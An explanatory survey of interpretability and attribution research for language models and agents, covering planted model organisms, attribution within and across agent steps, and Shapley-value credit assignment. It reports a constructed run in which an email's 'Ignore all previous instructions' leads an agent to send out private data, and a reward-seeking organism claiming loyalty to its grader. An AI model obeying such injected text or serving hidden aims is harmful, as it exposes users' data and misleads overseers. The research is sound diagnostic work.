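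The table shows each method's average accuracy, in per cent, for organisms that give no explanation, a true one or a false one.

| Method | What it adds to the ten decisions | None | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model | Its continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | How sensitive the decision is to each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
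| Relevance patching (RelP) | Each field's relevance, traced back through the network | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | Words that the intermediate layers point towards | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Token similarity | Words that most resemble the model's internal activity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labelled internal features linked to the decision | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracer | A map of how internal features affect one another | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
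| Tree vote | A vote among random trees that fit the ten decisions | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | The decision on the most similar car | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

Asking the organism for its reason works better than any tool when the answer is true. When it gives no reason or a false one, RelP does best, gaining 4.7 and 3.7 points respectively over the decisions alone. The four tools from the logit lens to the circuit tracer never gain more than half a point.

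The tree vote nearly matches RelP on organisms that give false reasons, even though it uses no language model and no information from inside the organism. It assumes only that the rule is a tree. RelP identifies fields better than its accuracy suggests. For organisms without explanations, it scored 78.4% on a measure combining the precision and recall of the named fields, compared with 61.6% for the decisions alone. The investigator often found the right fields but got the thresholds wrong, especially in deeper trees. With four fields, RelP's accuracy was only 60.8%.

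Zhong and colleagues also looked at why most tools failed. In a sample of 80 car-buying organisms, whether the rule used a field accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's field scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's. The logit lens mostly gave some fields high scores and others low ones regardless of the rule, so its scores reflected what the input was about rather than what the decision depended on. An automated research agent then tried 78 variants of the investigator over about 25 hours and improved on RelP by only one or two points.

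The ground truth here is which input fields affect the model's decisions. The researchers confirmed it by changing one field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the decision changed more than 1% of the time. They don't claim that the model contains anything like a tree. A tool that correctly described a different internal computation with the same results would get credit only if its description helped predict the decisions.

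### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

If model organisms are to serve as ground truth, a method's score shouldn't depend much on how the organisms were trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 organisms based on two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts.

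For each quirk they used up to seven training recipes. They trained some organisms on conversations that display the quirk, some on synthetic documents that mention it, and some on pairs of responses with the quirky one marked as preferred, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each of these three recipes came with and without unrelated training data. The seventh, "integrated" recipe added the quirk during the DPO stage of the model's original training. They tuned nearly all the variants to show a given quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's, so the strength of the quirk can't account for most of the differences they found.

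They tried four methods. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers. Activation steering exaggerates whatever training changed by adding the average difference between the organism's activations and the original model's. The logit lens translates activations into words, and the Jacobian lens does the same while correcting for changes in how successive layers represent information.

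| What varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training objective | Scores differed widely within each quirk. The integrated recipe was usually among the hardest for oracles and steering |
| Behaviour | The ranking of the recipes changed from quirk to quirk |
| Base model | Rankings were similar for Italian food but very different for cakes |
| Source of the training data | Submarine organisms trained on synthetic data were generally harder to read |
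| Unrelated data mixed in | In eight comparisons, oracle accuracy fell in two, rose in two and barely changed in four |
| Order of the training data | Little changed, in a test on the cake quirk only |

The largest effect came from distillation, where a new model learns from an existing organism's outputs. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in the students distilled from them, although the researchers had matched how often the two groups displayed it. The rate was 5.6% for students of DPO-trained organisms. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the stylistically odd data in ordinary organism training leaves a signature, which students don't inherit. This fits *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which found that the difference in activations was often enough to reveal a quirk. That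 study also found that adding a little unrelated data reliably hid the traces, but the larger experiment didn't reproduce this result.

Scores on a benchmark built with one training recipe therefore depend on the recipe as well as the method being tested. The quirks were trivial and the models small, so the size of the effect could differ in larger models. But the recipe also mattered in *AuditBench*, where models that learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations.

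### What makes an organism valid

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three requirements for a model organism. It should show the planted behaviour when its trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's general abilities, such as knowledge and conversation. Its written reasoning and activations should also look like the original's on ordinary prompts, so that a method can't succeed by detecting a side effect of training. Most earlier studies reported the first and left out much of the rest.

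They applied these criteria to 80 of the car-buying organisms that give no explanation. The organisms followed their rules, but their conversation scores had dropped to 86% of the original model's. A language model could tell their written reasoning from the original's about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the researchers asked one of these organisms to continue after "yes, because", it wrote nothing. A model that had learned the same rule without losing conversational ability might have written an answer the investigator could use.

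Wang and colleagues then retrained each organism with DPO to follow the same rule with less damage. The more an organism's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve. Changes in the validity measures accounted for a quarter of the variation in these gains beyond what tree depth explained. One organism's rule depended mainly on the brand. In the cases where a BMW led to "no", brand names appeared among the lens's top ten words 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. Average accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76. Damage to the organisms therefore probably explains at least some of the logit lens's poor results. But a correlation across organisms doesn't establish that the lens would beat the decisions-only baseline on undamaged ones.

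Correlations like these are easy to misread. Among the original organisms, general ability also predicted how well the investigator did with no tool, even though that investigator saw only ten correct decisions and never used the model's other abilities. This happened because some rules were simpler than others. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training them into a model does less damage to its general ability. The answers at the ends of a tree are random, so some trees collapse into simpler ones, and a single field reproduced 10 of the 20 two-field rules exactly on the test cases. Comparing each organism with its own retrained copy removes the problem, because both follow the same rule.

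More natural model organisms don't consistently reveal more or less of their trained bias. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show a demographic bias in medical questions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, and had an AI auditor examine 163 of these organisms. Racially biased organisms with better medical accuracy revealed more of their bias through the Jacobian lens, while gender-biased organisms that were better at conversation revealed less.

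The researchers recommend using DPO, leaving out general chat data, and blending the organism with the original model. The blended weights are (1 − q) times the original's plus q times the organism's. In an organism with an age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and fell below the researchers' threshold only at 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy and natural reasoning improved as q fell. The researchers warn that developers could over-optimise these measures too, since each is only a proxy for realism.

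A model organism can also fail to follow its planted aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model trained to put its user first that still claimed to be working for the grader on 5% of questions and for OpenAI's leadership on 7%. Earlier versions sometimes justified siding against the user by citing a ranking of whose instructions count most, although the training data contained no such ranking. According to *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), harmless later training can erase what researchers planted while preserving the model's abilities. Researchers therefore have to test the planted reason by intervention, on the exact version of the model that they use as ground truth.

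### From planted reasons to natural ones

If the shop trains its refund model to pay in full whenever memory contains a promise, and RelP correctly picks out the promise, the shop has learned that RelP can find a reason of this kind, planted in this way. That is a good reason to try RelP on the $80 refund, but it isn't enough to trust the answer, because nobody planted the cause of that refund. A natural habit may come from many kinds of text over a long period of training, and it may have several sufficient causes, whereas the planted one had a single clear trigger. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours acquired earlier in training to be harder to detect, although they haven't tested this.

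Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in their setting generalise to real models better than successes do. The setting is favourable, with labelled fields, short rules and an exact answer key, so a tool that performs poorly there is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. They call their negative results a lower bound on the difficulty.

The argument is sound if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the tool and the information was there to find. The information was there in these organisms, since RelP's scores separated relevant from irrelevant fields well for all ten fields. The sparse autoencoder's scores did no better than chance, so its output contained almost nothing about relevance for an investigator to use. This also answers the objection that the investigator may have misused a good tool, which is a real risk because *AuditBench* found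 tools that did well alone but didn't help its investigator agent.

Damage from training is a bigger problem for the argument. The sparse autoencoder and the circuit tracer use features learned from the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed the organism so much that those features fit it badly. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by mixing general text into the training, and the tools didn't improve. But Wang and colleagues examined a sample of those mixed organisms and found them less natural than the unmixed ones. The language model could identify their reasoning at least 96% of the time, and those trained with general web text lost more than a third of their conversation score. The check therefore doesn't rule out damage as the cause of the tools' poor results.

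Whether an organism is an easy test also depends on the method being tested. A narrowly trained organism can be easy for a method that compares it with the original model, because the traces of training stand out, but hard for one that reads the organism alone, because training has damaged what it reads. The two studies of the OLMo organisms are consistent with this. The integrated DPO recipe was among the hardest for oracles and steering when they used differences from the original model, but the logit lens, applied to the organisms alone, found more quirk-related words in the DPO-trained ones.

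The sparse autoencoder's failure is therefore good evidence against relying on it to find which inputs drive a small, narrowly fine-tuned model, but weaker evidence about a large model whose behaviors arose in ordinary training. Repeating the test on undamaged model organisms made with several training methods, including some distilled ones, would make a failure much harder to dismiss.

Even perfect ground truth about the model covers only part of an LLM-based system, so researchers also inject errors into agent runs and faults into the infrastructure around the model.

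## Why does explaining each model call not explain the system?

A model call is one request to a language model. The refund agent made several. In one call it wrote a search query, in another it read the results and decided to check its memory, and in the last it requested $80. Researchers have good methods for finding which parts of the input influenced a single call's output. But the agent's earlier actions, the search engine and the memory store determined much of the last call's input, and an explanation of that call doesn't cover how they did so.

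### Attribution within one call

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explain a mistake by comparing the wrong token with one that would have been right. In the refund run these might be "80" and "40", and the quantity to explain is the difference between their logits:

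Δℓ = ℓ(80) − ℓ(40)

A difference of 1 means that the model gives "80" about 2.7 times the probability of "40". Layer-wise relevance propagation then works backwards through the network and gives each input token a share of the difference. Tokens with positive relevance favoured "80", and those with negative relevance favoured "40". In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas and a very small model writes a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the request had no negative relevance, so the instruction wasn't making the comma less likely, whereas in a larger model of the same family it was.

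Other methods change the input and observe the output. The simplest, leave-one-out, deletes one sentence and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. Another, ContextCite, deletes many random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results.

Researchers can also attribute an output to parts inside the model. Relevance propagation gives a score for every layer. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy some of the internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match. Suppose one prompt is "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and the other is "Where is the Colosseum?" If copying one layer's activity from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that layer carries the information about the landmark.

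All these methods examine one part of a call while keeping the rest fixed, and within those limits they can work well. Tan and colleagues found that masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to make the model abandon its wrong choice. But they had trouble finding agent failures to which the method applied. They collected 300 failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of long agent tasks, with inputs averaging 12,374 tokens. Each failure had to have a single token at which the run went wrong, a replacement that would correct it, and a logit difference above 1. Only 17% met these conditions. The conditions also exclude cases where a model this small (4 billion parameters) would have failed even with the right token, so 17% isn't the method's success rate. But it suggests that few of these failures can be traced to one clear choice between two tokens, and Tan and colleagues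 leave errors that build up over several steps to future work.

### When an action changes the next input

Suppose attribution shows that the sentence "we give full refunds on all returns", from last year's policy, pushed the refund model towards $80. That may be a faithful explanation of the last call, but the manager will also want to know why the old policy was in the input. Perhaps the agent searched for "headphones returns policy" without asking for the current version. An attribution for that earlier call might show why the agent chose that query. Or perhaps the query was fine and nobody had updated the search index, in which case no attribution for any model call will reveal the fault.

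Even explaining every call wouldn't establish what the outcome depended on. If the agent had seen the current policy, it might have searched its memory again, found a promise of a full refund and still paid $80. Attribution for the last call can't show this, because it works only on the text that the run produced. To find out, someone would have to give the agent the current policy and let it continue from there.

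Agents also make it hard to find the matched prompts that activation patching needs, such as two prompts about landmarks that are identical except for one name. Two moments in an agent's work usually differ in the task, the documents on screen and everything the agent has done so far.

### An error that researchers could predict and correct

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* tests how well standard interpretability tools explain one common mistake. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, as a web-browsing agent on live websites. At every step, the prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three previous steps and a list of available actions, and it told the agent to choose only from that list. They counted an action as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the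 car dealer CarMax's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, although it could have clicked "Shop". Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions were hallucinated.

The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.80. This means the probe scores a randomly chosen hallucinated action higher than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time.

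They then used the probes to steer the model, by adding to its activity a vector that pointed towards the "valid" side of a probe's boundary. They also tried strengthening and weakening the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
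|---|---|---|
| Steering as the model starts to name the page element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same steering, with the action list in another format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Best combination of attention heads and feed-forward layers | 8.9% | 2.4% |

If the rates in the first row held for all the agent's actions, steering would cut hallucinations from 326 per thousand actions to about 95, of which 47 would be new. That is a large improvement, but the percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 hallucinated and 129 valid actions. A hallucinated action also counted as "fixed" if its replacement was on the list, whether or not the replacement helped with the task.

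The probe makes its prediction early, but steering works best later, when the model starts to name a page element. By then, the model has already written a sentence about its plan and chosen a type of action. Steering at the earlier point fixed fewer than half of the hallucinations. So the successful intervention may correct a late decision without changing whatever led to it.

The search for the responsible components was less successful. The researchers tried dozens of combinations, and the best one tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of three feed-forward layers. Amplifying a single feed-forward layer could make the model produce invalid actions, but these were garbled strings of characters, whereas the natural hallucinations were sensible phrases, such as "Search make, model, or keyword", that fitted a reasonable plan for some other website.

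The researchers also looked for the part of the input responsible, mainly in cases where the model had invented a "Search" element. When they added noise to the model's representation of the action list, the probability of "Search" fell to 0.33, while noise in the task description left it at 0.67. The list therefore influenced the hallucination, but this doesn't explain why the model invented an element that wasn't on it. For valid actions, even the relevant part of the input varied. In about half of them, the agent had used the same page element before. Either the list or the agent's history was then enough, as with the two arsonists, and the agent could recover the name from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

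Finally, they tried to create matched pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen and rerunning the step. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of these cases. When the runs continued, the original and altered runs chose the same next action only 28% of the time and soon reached different pages, which left nothing comparable to patch.

Prediction and control don't explain the hallucinations here because both can succeed without identifying the cause. A probe needs only some signal that correlates with hallucination. Steering provides causal evidence that the direction affects the output, but like a fixed $40 limit on refunds, it can work whatever caused the error. The drop from 85% to 58% when the researchers replaced the original list format with numbered items suggests that the direction partly reflects the format. It can't reflect only the format, or steering would have stopped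 working altogether. A developer could use this method now to reduce the number of invented search boxes, but would learn little from it about how to write the prompt or the action list so that the agent doesn't invent them.

The study covers one kind of error in one small model, so errors in a larger agent might be easier to locate. But the lack of matched pairs comes from the agent's changing situation rather than the model's size.

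### Stable rankings and failed runs

Chaduvula and colleagues compared static tasks with agents and concluded that attribution gives stable results on the former but can't reliably diagnose failures of the latter. Their evidence for stability comes from classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They perturbed the advertisements slightly and measured how well attribution preserved its ranking of the words, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. The correlation was 0.86 for a very simple model, logistic regression on word frequencies, and 0.61 for a small neural network, so stability depended heavily on the model even on this static task.

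For the agents, they contrasted their overall ranking of the six faults with the marks for each run. They didn't attribute any of the agents' outputs to the model's input text, or test whether such attributions were stable. The ranking can't diagnose a single run, but a list of the words that matter most across all the job advertisements can't explain the classification of any particular one either.

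The fault marks did show differences that a success rate would not. In the airline tasks, losing track of the state was more common in failed runs, but incorrect tool calls were more common in successful ones (45%, against 32% of failures), perhaps because agents that attempt more also make more small, recoverable mistakes. On AssistantBench, a set of open-ended web tasks, 48% of the failed runs were marked for choosing the wrong tool, and none of the successful runs were. The researchers call such errors hard blockers, but only two of the 33 runs succeeded. Even if the 15 marked runs were no more likely to fail than the others, there would be a 29% chance that neither success was among them.

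Neither approach was tested on failures with a known cause, so the study can't establish that one diagnoses better than the other. A fair comparison would apply both to the same failed runs, ask the same question about each run, and check the answers against causes that the researchers had confirmed by intervention. Stability would not be enough, since a method that always named the last tool call as the cause would be perfectly stable even when it was wrong.

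### Finding the step, then the sentence

Attribution can at least address one action in one run. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches the whole history before an action for what led to it, even when the action isn't an obvious error. In its opening example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund. The customer is happy and nothing has failed, but the method traces the refund to a memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

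The method first looks for the influential steps. It takes the action that the agent actually chose, a, and shows the model the recorded history one component at a time: the user's message, then a thought, then a tool result, and so on. After each component Cᵢ it calculates how likely the model is to produce a, and the score is the change:

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the probability of an $80 request is 0.05 given the customer's message, 0.40 given the old policy as well, and 0.80 given the note in memory too. The policy gets a score of ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, and the note gets ln(0.80/0.40), or 0.69. If the note alone would also have raised the probability to 0.40, putting it first would swap the two scores. Components added early can therefore get more credit than equally influential ones added later. The Shapley value addresses this by averaging each component's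 score over all possible orders.

The method then scores the sentences within each high-scoring component. It adds two quantities: how much log-probability the action loses when a sentence s disappears from the history H up to that point, and how the log-probability given s alone compares with that given all of H. The term for the full history cancels, which leaves

score(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H without s).

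A sentence therefore ranks highly if it supports the action well by itself and the remaining text supports it poorly.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they had constructed. In one, a retrieved email contained the instruction "Ignore all previous instructions" and the agent sent out private data. The method picked out the email and then the injected instruction. Five people also marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those marked by all five. The method's top sentence was among these sentences 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. These percentages match 15 and 13 cases out of 16, so the advantage may be as small as two cases.

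The test also scored only the second of the method's two stages, which picks out sentences within the components that the first stage selected. There was no comparable score for the first stage. People wrote the answer key after reading the history, and Jacovi and Goldberg would regard agreement with such a key as a measure of plausibility. People are probably right about the cause when a run is built around an obvious injected instruction, but they are less reliable in an ordinary run where five documents all look relevant.

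### Larger tests of the first stage

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the step-finding method on a much larger scale in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They labelled 1,351 runs with one main cause each. Language models drafted and checked the labels, and people reviewed them. The method ranked the labelled component first in 36.9% of runs.

Which method was more accurate depended on the kind of action, so an engineer needs to know what kind of behaviour needs explaining before choosing one. For ordinary actions that advanced the user's task, the step-finding method was right 62.1% of the time and leave-one-out 37.2%. For unsafe actions on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, the step-finding method was right 35.1% of the time and leave-one-out 60.2%. For refusals to do something unsafe, the step-finding method was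 right only 15.4% of the time.

Giving each action one main cause also hides an ambiguity, because asking why an agent took an action can mean more than one question, each with its own correct answer. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation. It cancels because the policy allows it and the customer has confirmed, but it picks that particular reservation because the customer gave its number at the start.

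Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, each with one labelled source. When they ran the step-finding method on three small models in place of the agent's own, it ranked the correct source first in 26%, 0.1% and 6.5% of cases. The test was partly unfair because the method couldn't take the question into account and was designed to use the agent's own model. But the histories had a median of 23 steps, so guessing would have been right about 4% of the time, and a score of 0.1% means the method consistently ranked something else higher. At least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the benchmark's labels because another source was also plausible.

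The researchers' own method compares the action with an alternative drawn from the question, and it ranked the right source first 64.5% of the time. Its most revealing mistakes were about where a value came from. In one run, a customer-service agent found a postcode in a customer's order history at step 12, used it to change a pending order at step 17, and later used it again in the address update being explained. The method ranked step 17 first, which the benchmark counts as wrong because the postcode first appeared at step 12. But the model may well have copied the postcode from the more recent text. If so, step 17 is the correct source for the last call, although step 12 is still the correct source for the run as a whole.

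Methods like these search the whole history but still explain only one call. If leave-one-out deletes the refund agent's search query from the record, the old policy that the query retrieved stays in the record. The query will probably get little credit, even though the model would never have received the policy without it.

### Documents that help the agent find other documents

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) removed documents from an agent's runs and let it continue, so that its later searches could change too. The agent, also based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions from HotpotQA by searching Wikipedia up to four times. One question asked which party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It then searched for her name and found the answer. The first passage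 alone would be useless for answering the question, but without it the agent wouldn't have known whom to look up.

To find out how common this is, they measured each document in two ways. To measure its usefulness alone, they gave a language model the question and that one document, and checked whether its answer was better than its answer with no document. To measure its effect on the run, they deleted the document at the step where the agent had read it and continued from there. They then combined the changes in the quality of the final answer, how well the next query retrieved the necessary documents, and the number of searches into a single score. A document with no effect on any of these scored exactly 1.4, and they counted a higher score as a sign that the document had helped the agent.

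The table divides 23,322 observations of documents in 1,000 sampled questions, after the exclusion of runs that ended in one turn.

| | Removal hurt the run | Removal had no net effect or helped |
|---|---|---|
| Useful alone | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Not useful alone | 35.7% | 61.0% |

A document's usefulness alone and the effect of removing it had a rank correlation of −0.026, which is close to zero. Only 3.3% of the documents were useful alone, and 36.9% hurt the run when removed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the 35.7% that hurt the run when removed but were not useful alone "bridge evidence". They warn against treating this share as a separate discovery, because it would be 35.6% if the two properties were unrelated.

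The low correlation is limited as evidence because the first measure hardly varied. Most single passages can't answer a question that needs two facts, and the model's answers were almost always wrong with or without them. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using search software's document scores, which vary much more, and again found almost no correlation (−0.016). For this comparison, they had to leave out the 59% of observations in which their two scoring systems disagreed.

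It is also doubtful that the agent needed a third of the documents it read. The average document scored 1.391, just below the point of no effect, meaning that answers were on average very slightly better after a removal. Any change to the text can change what an agent does next, and some of those changes will make the answer worse by chance. The study had no control for this, such as rewording an irrelevant document and continuing in the same way. Without one, we can't separate the documents the agent needed from those whose removal merely disturbed the run.

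The evidence for how bridge documents work is more direct. The researchers identified the people, places and other named things in each document. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This fits the Lingle example but doesn't establish that bridge documents in particular supply those names. When the researchers tested that, the result changed direction between their pilot and the full study.

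### A correct citation and a source that was used

Many systems cite documents in their answers, and readers naturally take the citations to show where the answers came from. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement attached to it, which anyone can check by reading the document. But to say that the system used the document is to make a causal claim about the run, namely that the document influenced what the system did.

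The agent used the passage that named Lingle, but that passage would be an incorrect citation for her party because it doesn't mention one. Conversely, if the agent had already learned that she was a Republican and then retrieved another passage that confirmed it, the new passage would be a correct citation even though removing it would change nothing.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such a passage causally inert, which is slightly too strong. Either passage may have been enough by itself, so to show that the new one did not contribute, an investigator would also have to remove anything that could have replaced it, including any statement of the same fact in the agent's notes.

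In the shop, the difference could stay hidden for months. Suppose a customer returns an unopened speaker, and the agent refunds the full $50 and cites the current policy, which allows full refunds on unopened items. If the agent was instead following a note in memory that promises this customer full refunds on everything, the shop will lose money when the same customer next returns an opened item. An auditor who checked every citation against the policy would have found nothing wrong with the first refund.

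## How can credit be divided among components that interact?

The auditor could find out whether the agent had followed the policy or the note in memory by deleting the note and running the refund again. Engineers use a similar procedure, called ablation, to measure what a component contributes to a system. They score the system on a set of tasks, remove the component and score the system again. Ablation works well when components don't affect one another, but the components of an LLM-based system usually interact.

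### Removing one component at a time

An ablation is informative only if everything else stays the same. If an engineer removes the agent's memory and also shortens the prompt, the change in the score no longer measures the effect of the memory alone, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out.

*YouRA* (2026) reports an ablation of an agent that carries out research projects. The ablation removed four components in turn: the tools, a reflection step that can trigger a redesign, a stored record of the project's state, and a separate controller. Ten tasks and three Claude models gave 30 comparisons per component. Every removal lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, but no two of the four drops differed reliably. The results therefore show that all four components help, but not which one matters most.

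A component's contribution can also change with the task. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, gave a coding agent several aids for setting up simulations. With a fluid-dynamics simulator, the most useful aid was a check that stopped the agent from finishing while files were missing. With a molecular-dynamics simulator, memory and document search produced the gain. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), one part of a program that improves agent harnesses mattered little on one benchmark, but removing it erased most of the improvement on two others.

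A more basic problem is that other components can make up for the missing one. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score at 14, so each gets zero credit, although together they produced the full score.

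Partial overlap causes the same problem. In one of the medical cases, removal credited agent A with 0 points, B with 8 and C with 0. These figures would result if B alone earned 14 points, A alone earned 6 of the same points, and C added nothing. Removing A would then leave the score unchanged because B covers A's 6 points. Removing B would lower the score by only 8 because A still supplies the other 6. Neither agent would get credit for the 6 points that both could supply.

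### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value solves this by averaging each component's contribution over every order in which the components can join. If A joins first, it adds 6 points and B then adds 8. If B joins first, it adds 14 and A adds nothing. The averages are 3 for A and 11 for B, which add up to 14 and are the values Jiang and colleagues report for this case.

In general, let N be the set of all n components and v(S) the system's score with only the components in S. The Shapley value of component i is

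φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who devised the measure, described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) as what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed group.

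Its main attraction is a set of properties, or axioms, that seem fair:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between the full system's score and the score with nothing in place.
- **Symmetry:** two components that add the same amount to every combination get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a component that adds nothing to any combination gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two parts, such as points for accuracy and points for tone, a component's share is the sum of its shares in each part.

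Only the Shapley value satisfies all four, because any table of scores can be rewritten as a set of bonuses and penalties that each apply only when every member of some group is present. In the medical case, A brings a bonus of 6, B brings a bonus of 14, and having both brings a penalty of 6 for the overlap. Symmetry and the dummy axiom require splitting each amount equally within its group, and additivity means adding up each component's shares. A gets 6 − 3 = 3 and B gets 14 − 3 = 11, as before.

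The calculation needs a score for every combination of components, and n components have 2ⁿ combinations. Five components have 32, and twenty have more than a million. Engineers also have to test each combination on many tasks, often several times. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that one complete test of its puzzle-solving system costs about $2,400, and its analysis relies mainly on a single test. At that price, testing every combination of five components once would cost about $77,000.

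Sampling some of the orders at random takes less computation but introduces some error into the estimates. Engineers can also test a carefully chosen half of the combinations, such as 8 of the 16 for four components, but then they can't separate some of the interactions from one another.

Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns. A language model reads the record of one run and works out which agents' contributions were enough to support each part of the result, and software calculates Shapley values from that. In 50 medical cases with three agents, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact ones, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time. The test was favourable because the agents worked separately, so removing one couldn't change what the others wrote. Even then, when a language model judged the same answers three times, its verdicts differed on 22% of the scoring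 criteria for at least one combination of agents. The researchers left those criteria out of the main comparison.

### Two faults that are both needed, and two that are each enough

Blame can be divided in the same way as credit. Suppose the refund agent overpays only if it searches without asking for the current policy and then fails to check the date on what it finds. In one failed run, it made both mistakes. If the agent redoes either step, it gets that step wrong again 30% of the time. Let v(S) be the chance of an overpayment when the steps in S stay as they were and the agent redoes the others. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this definition for a failure of this kind.

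| Steps kept as they were | Chance of an overpayment |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Search only | 0.3 |
| Date check only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

The two mistakes together raise the chance from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the search lowers the chance from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing only the date check has the same effect, so the one-at-a-time effects sum to 1.4, well above the total. Keeping one mistake while the agent redraws the other step raises the chance by only 0.21, and the two increases sum to 0.42, well below the total. The Shapley value averages the two figures for each step, (0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455, and the two shares sum to the total effect of 0.91.

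When the old policy and the note in memory are each enough to produce the $80 refund, removing either one alone doesn't change the refund, so one-at-a-time removal assigns no blame to either. Legal and philosophical tests of whether harm would have happened "but for" some event have the same well-known problem. In the Shapley calculation, whichever fault is added first adds the whole overpayment and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a share of 0.5.

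That is better than clearing both of blame, but the number omits what the manager most needs to know. The two steps in the earlier example would also get exactly 0.5 each if the agent never repeated a mistake on a redraw.

| | Both faults needed | Either fault enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one fault | Prevents the overpayment | Changes nothing |
| Correct both faults | Prevents the overpayment | Prevents the overpayment |
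| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The manager could avoid this ambiguity by also asking for the effects of removing each component and each pair. For ten components, this requires testing 56 combinations, including the full system, instead of all 1,024. These tests would still miss a failure with three separate causes, each sufficient by itself.

A result can depend on both necessary and interchangeable causes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example from earlier work, in which beetles' wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetles have either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, because the wings wouldn't have grown so long without it, whereas neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues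 object that the Shapley value would divide credit among all three. The ranking would still be sensible here, with 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, but the fractions alone don't show that the temperature was necessary.

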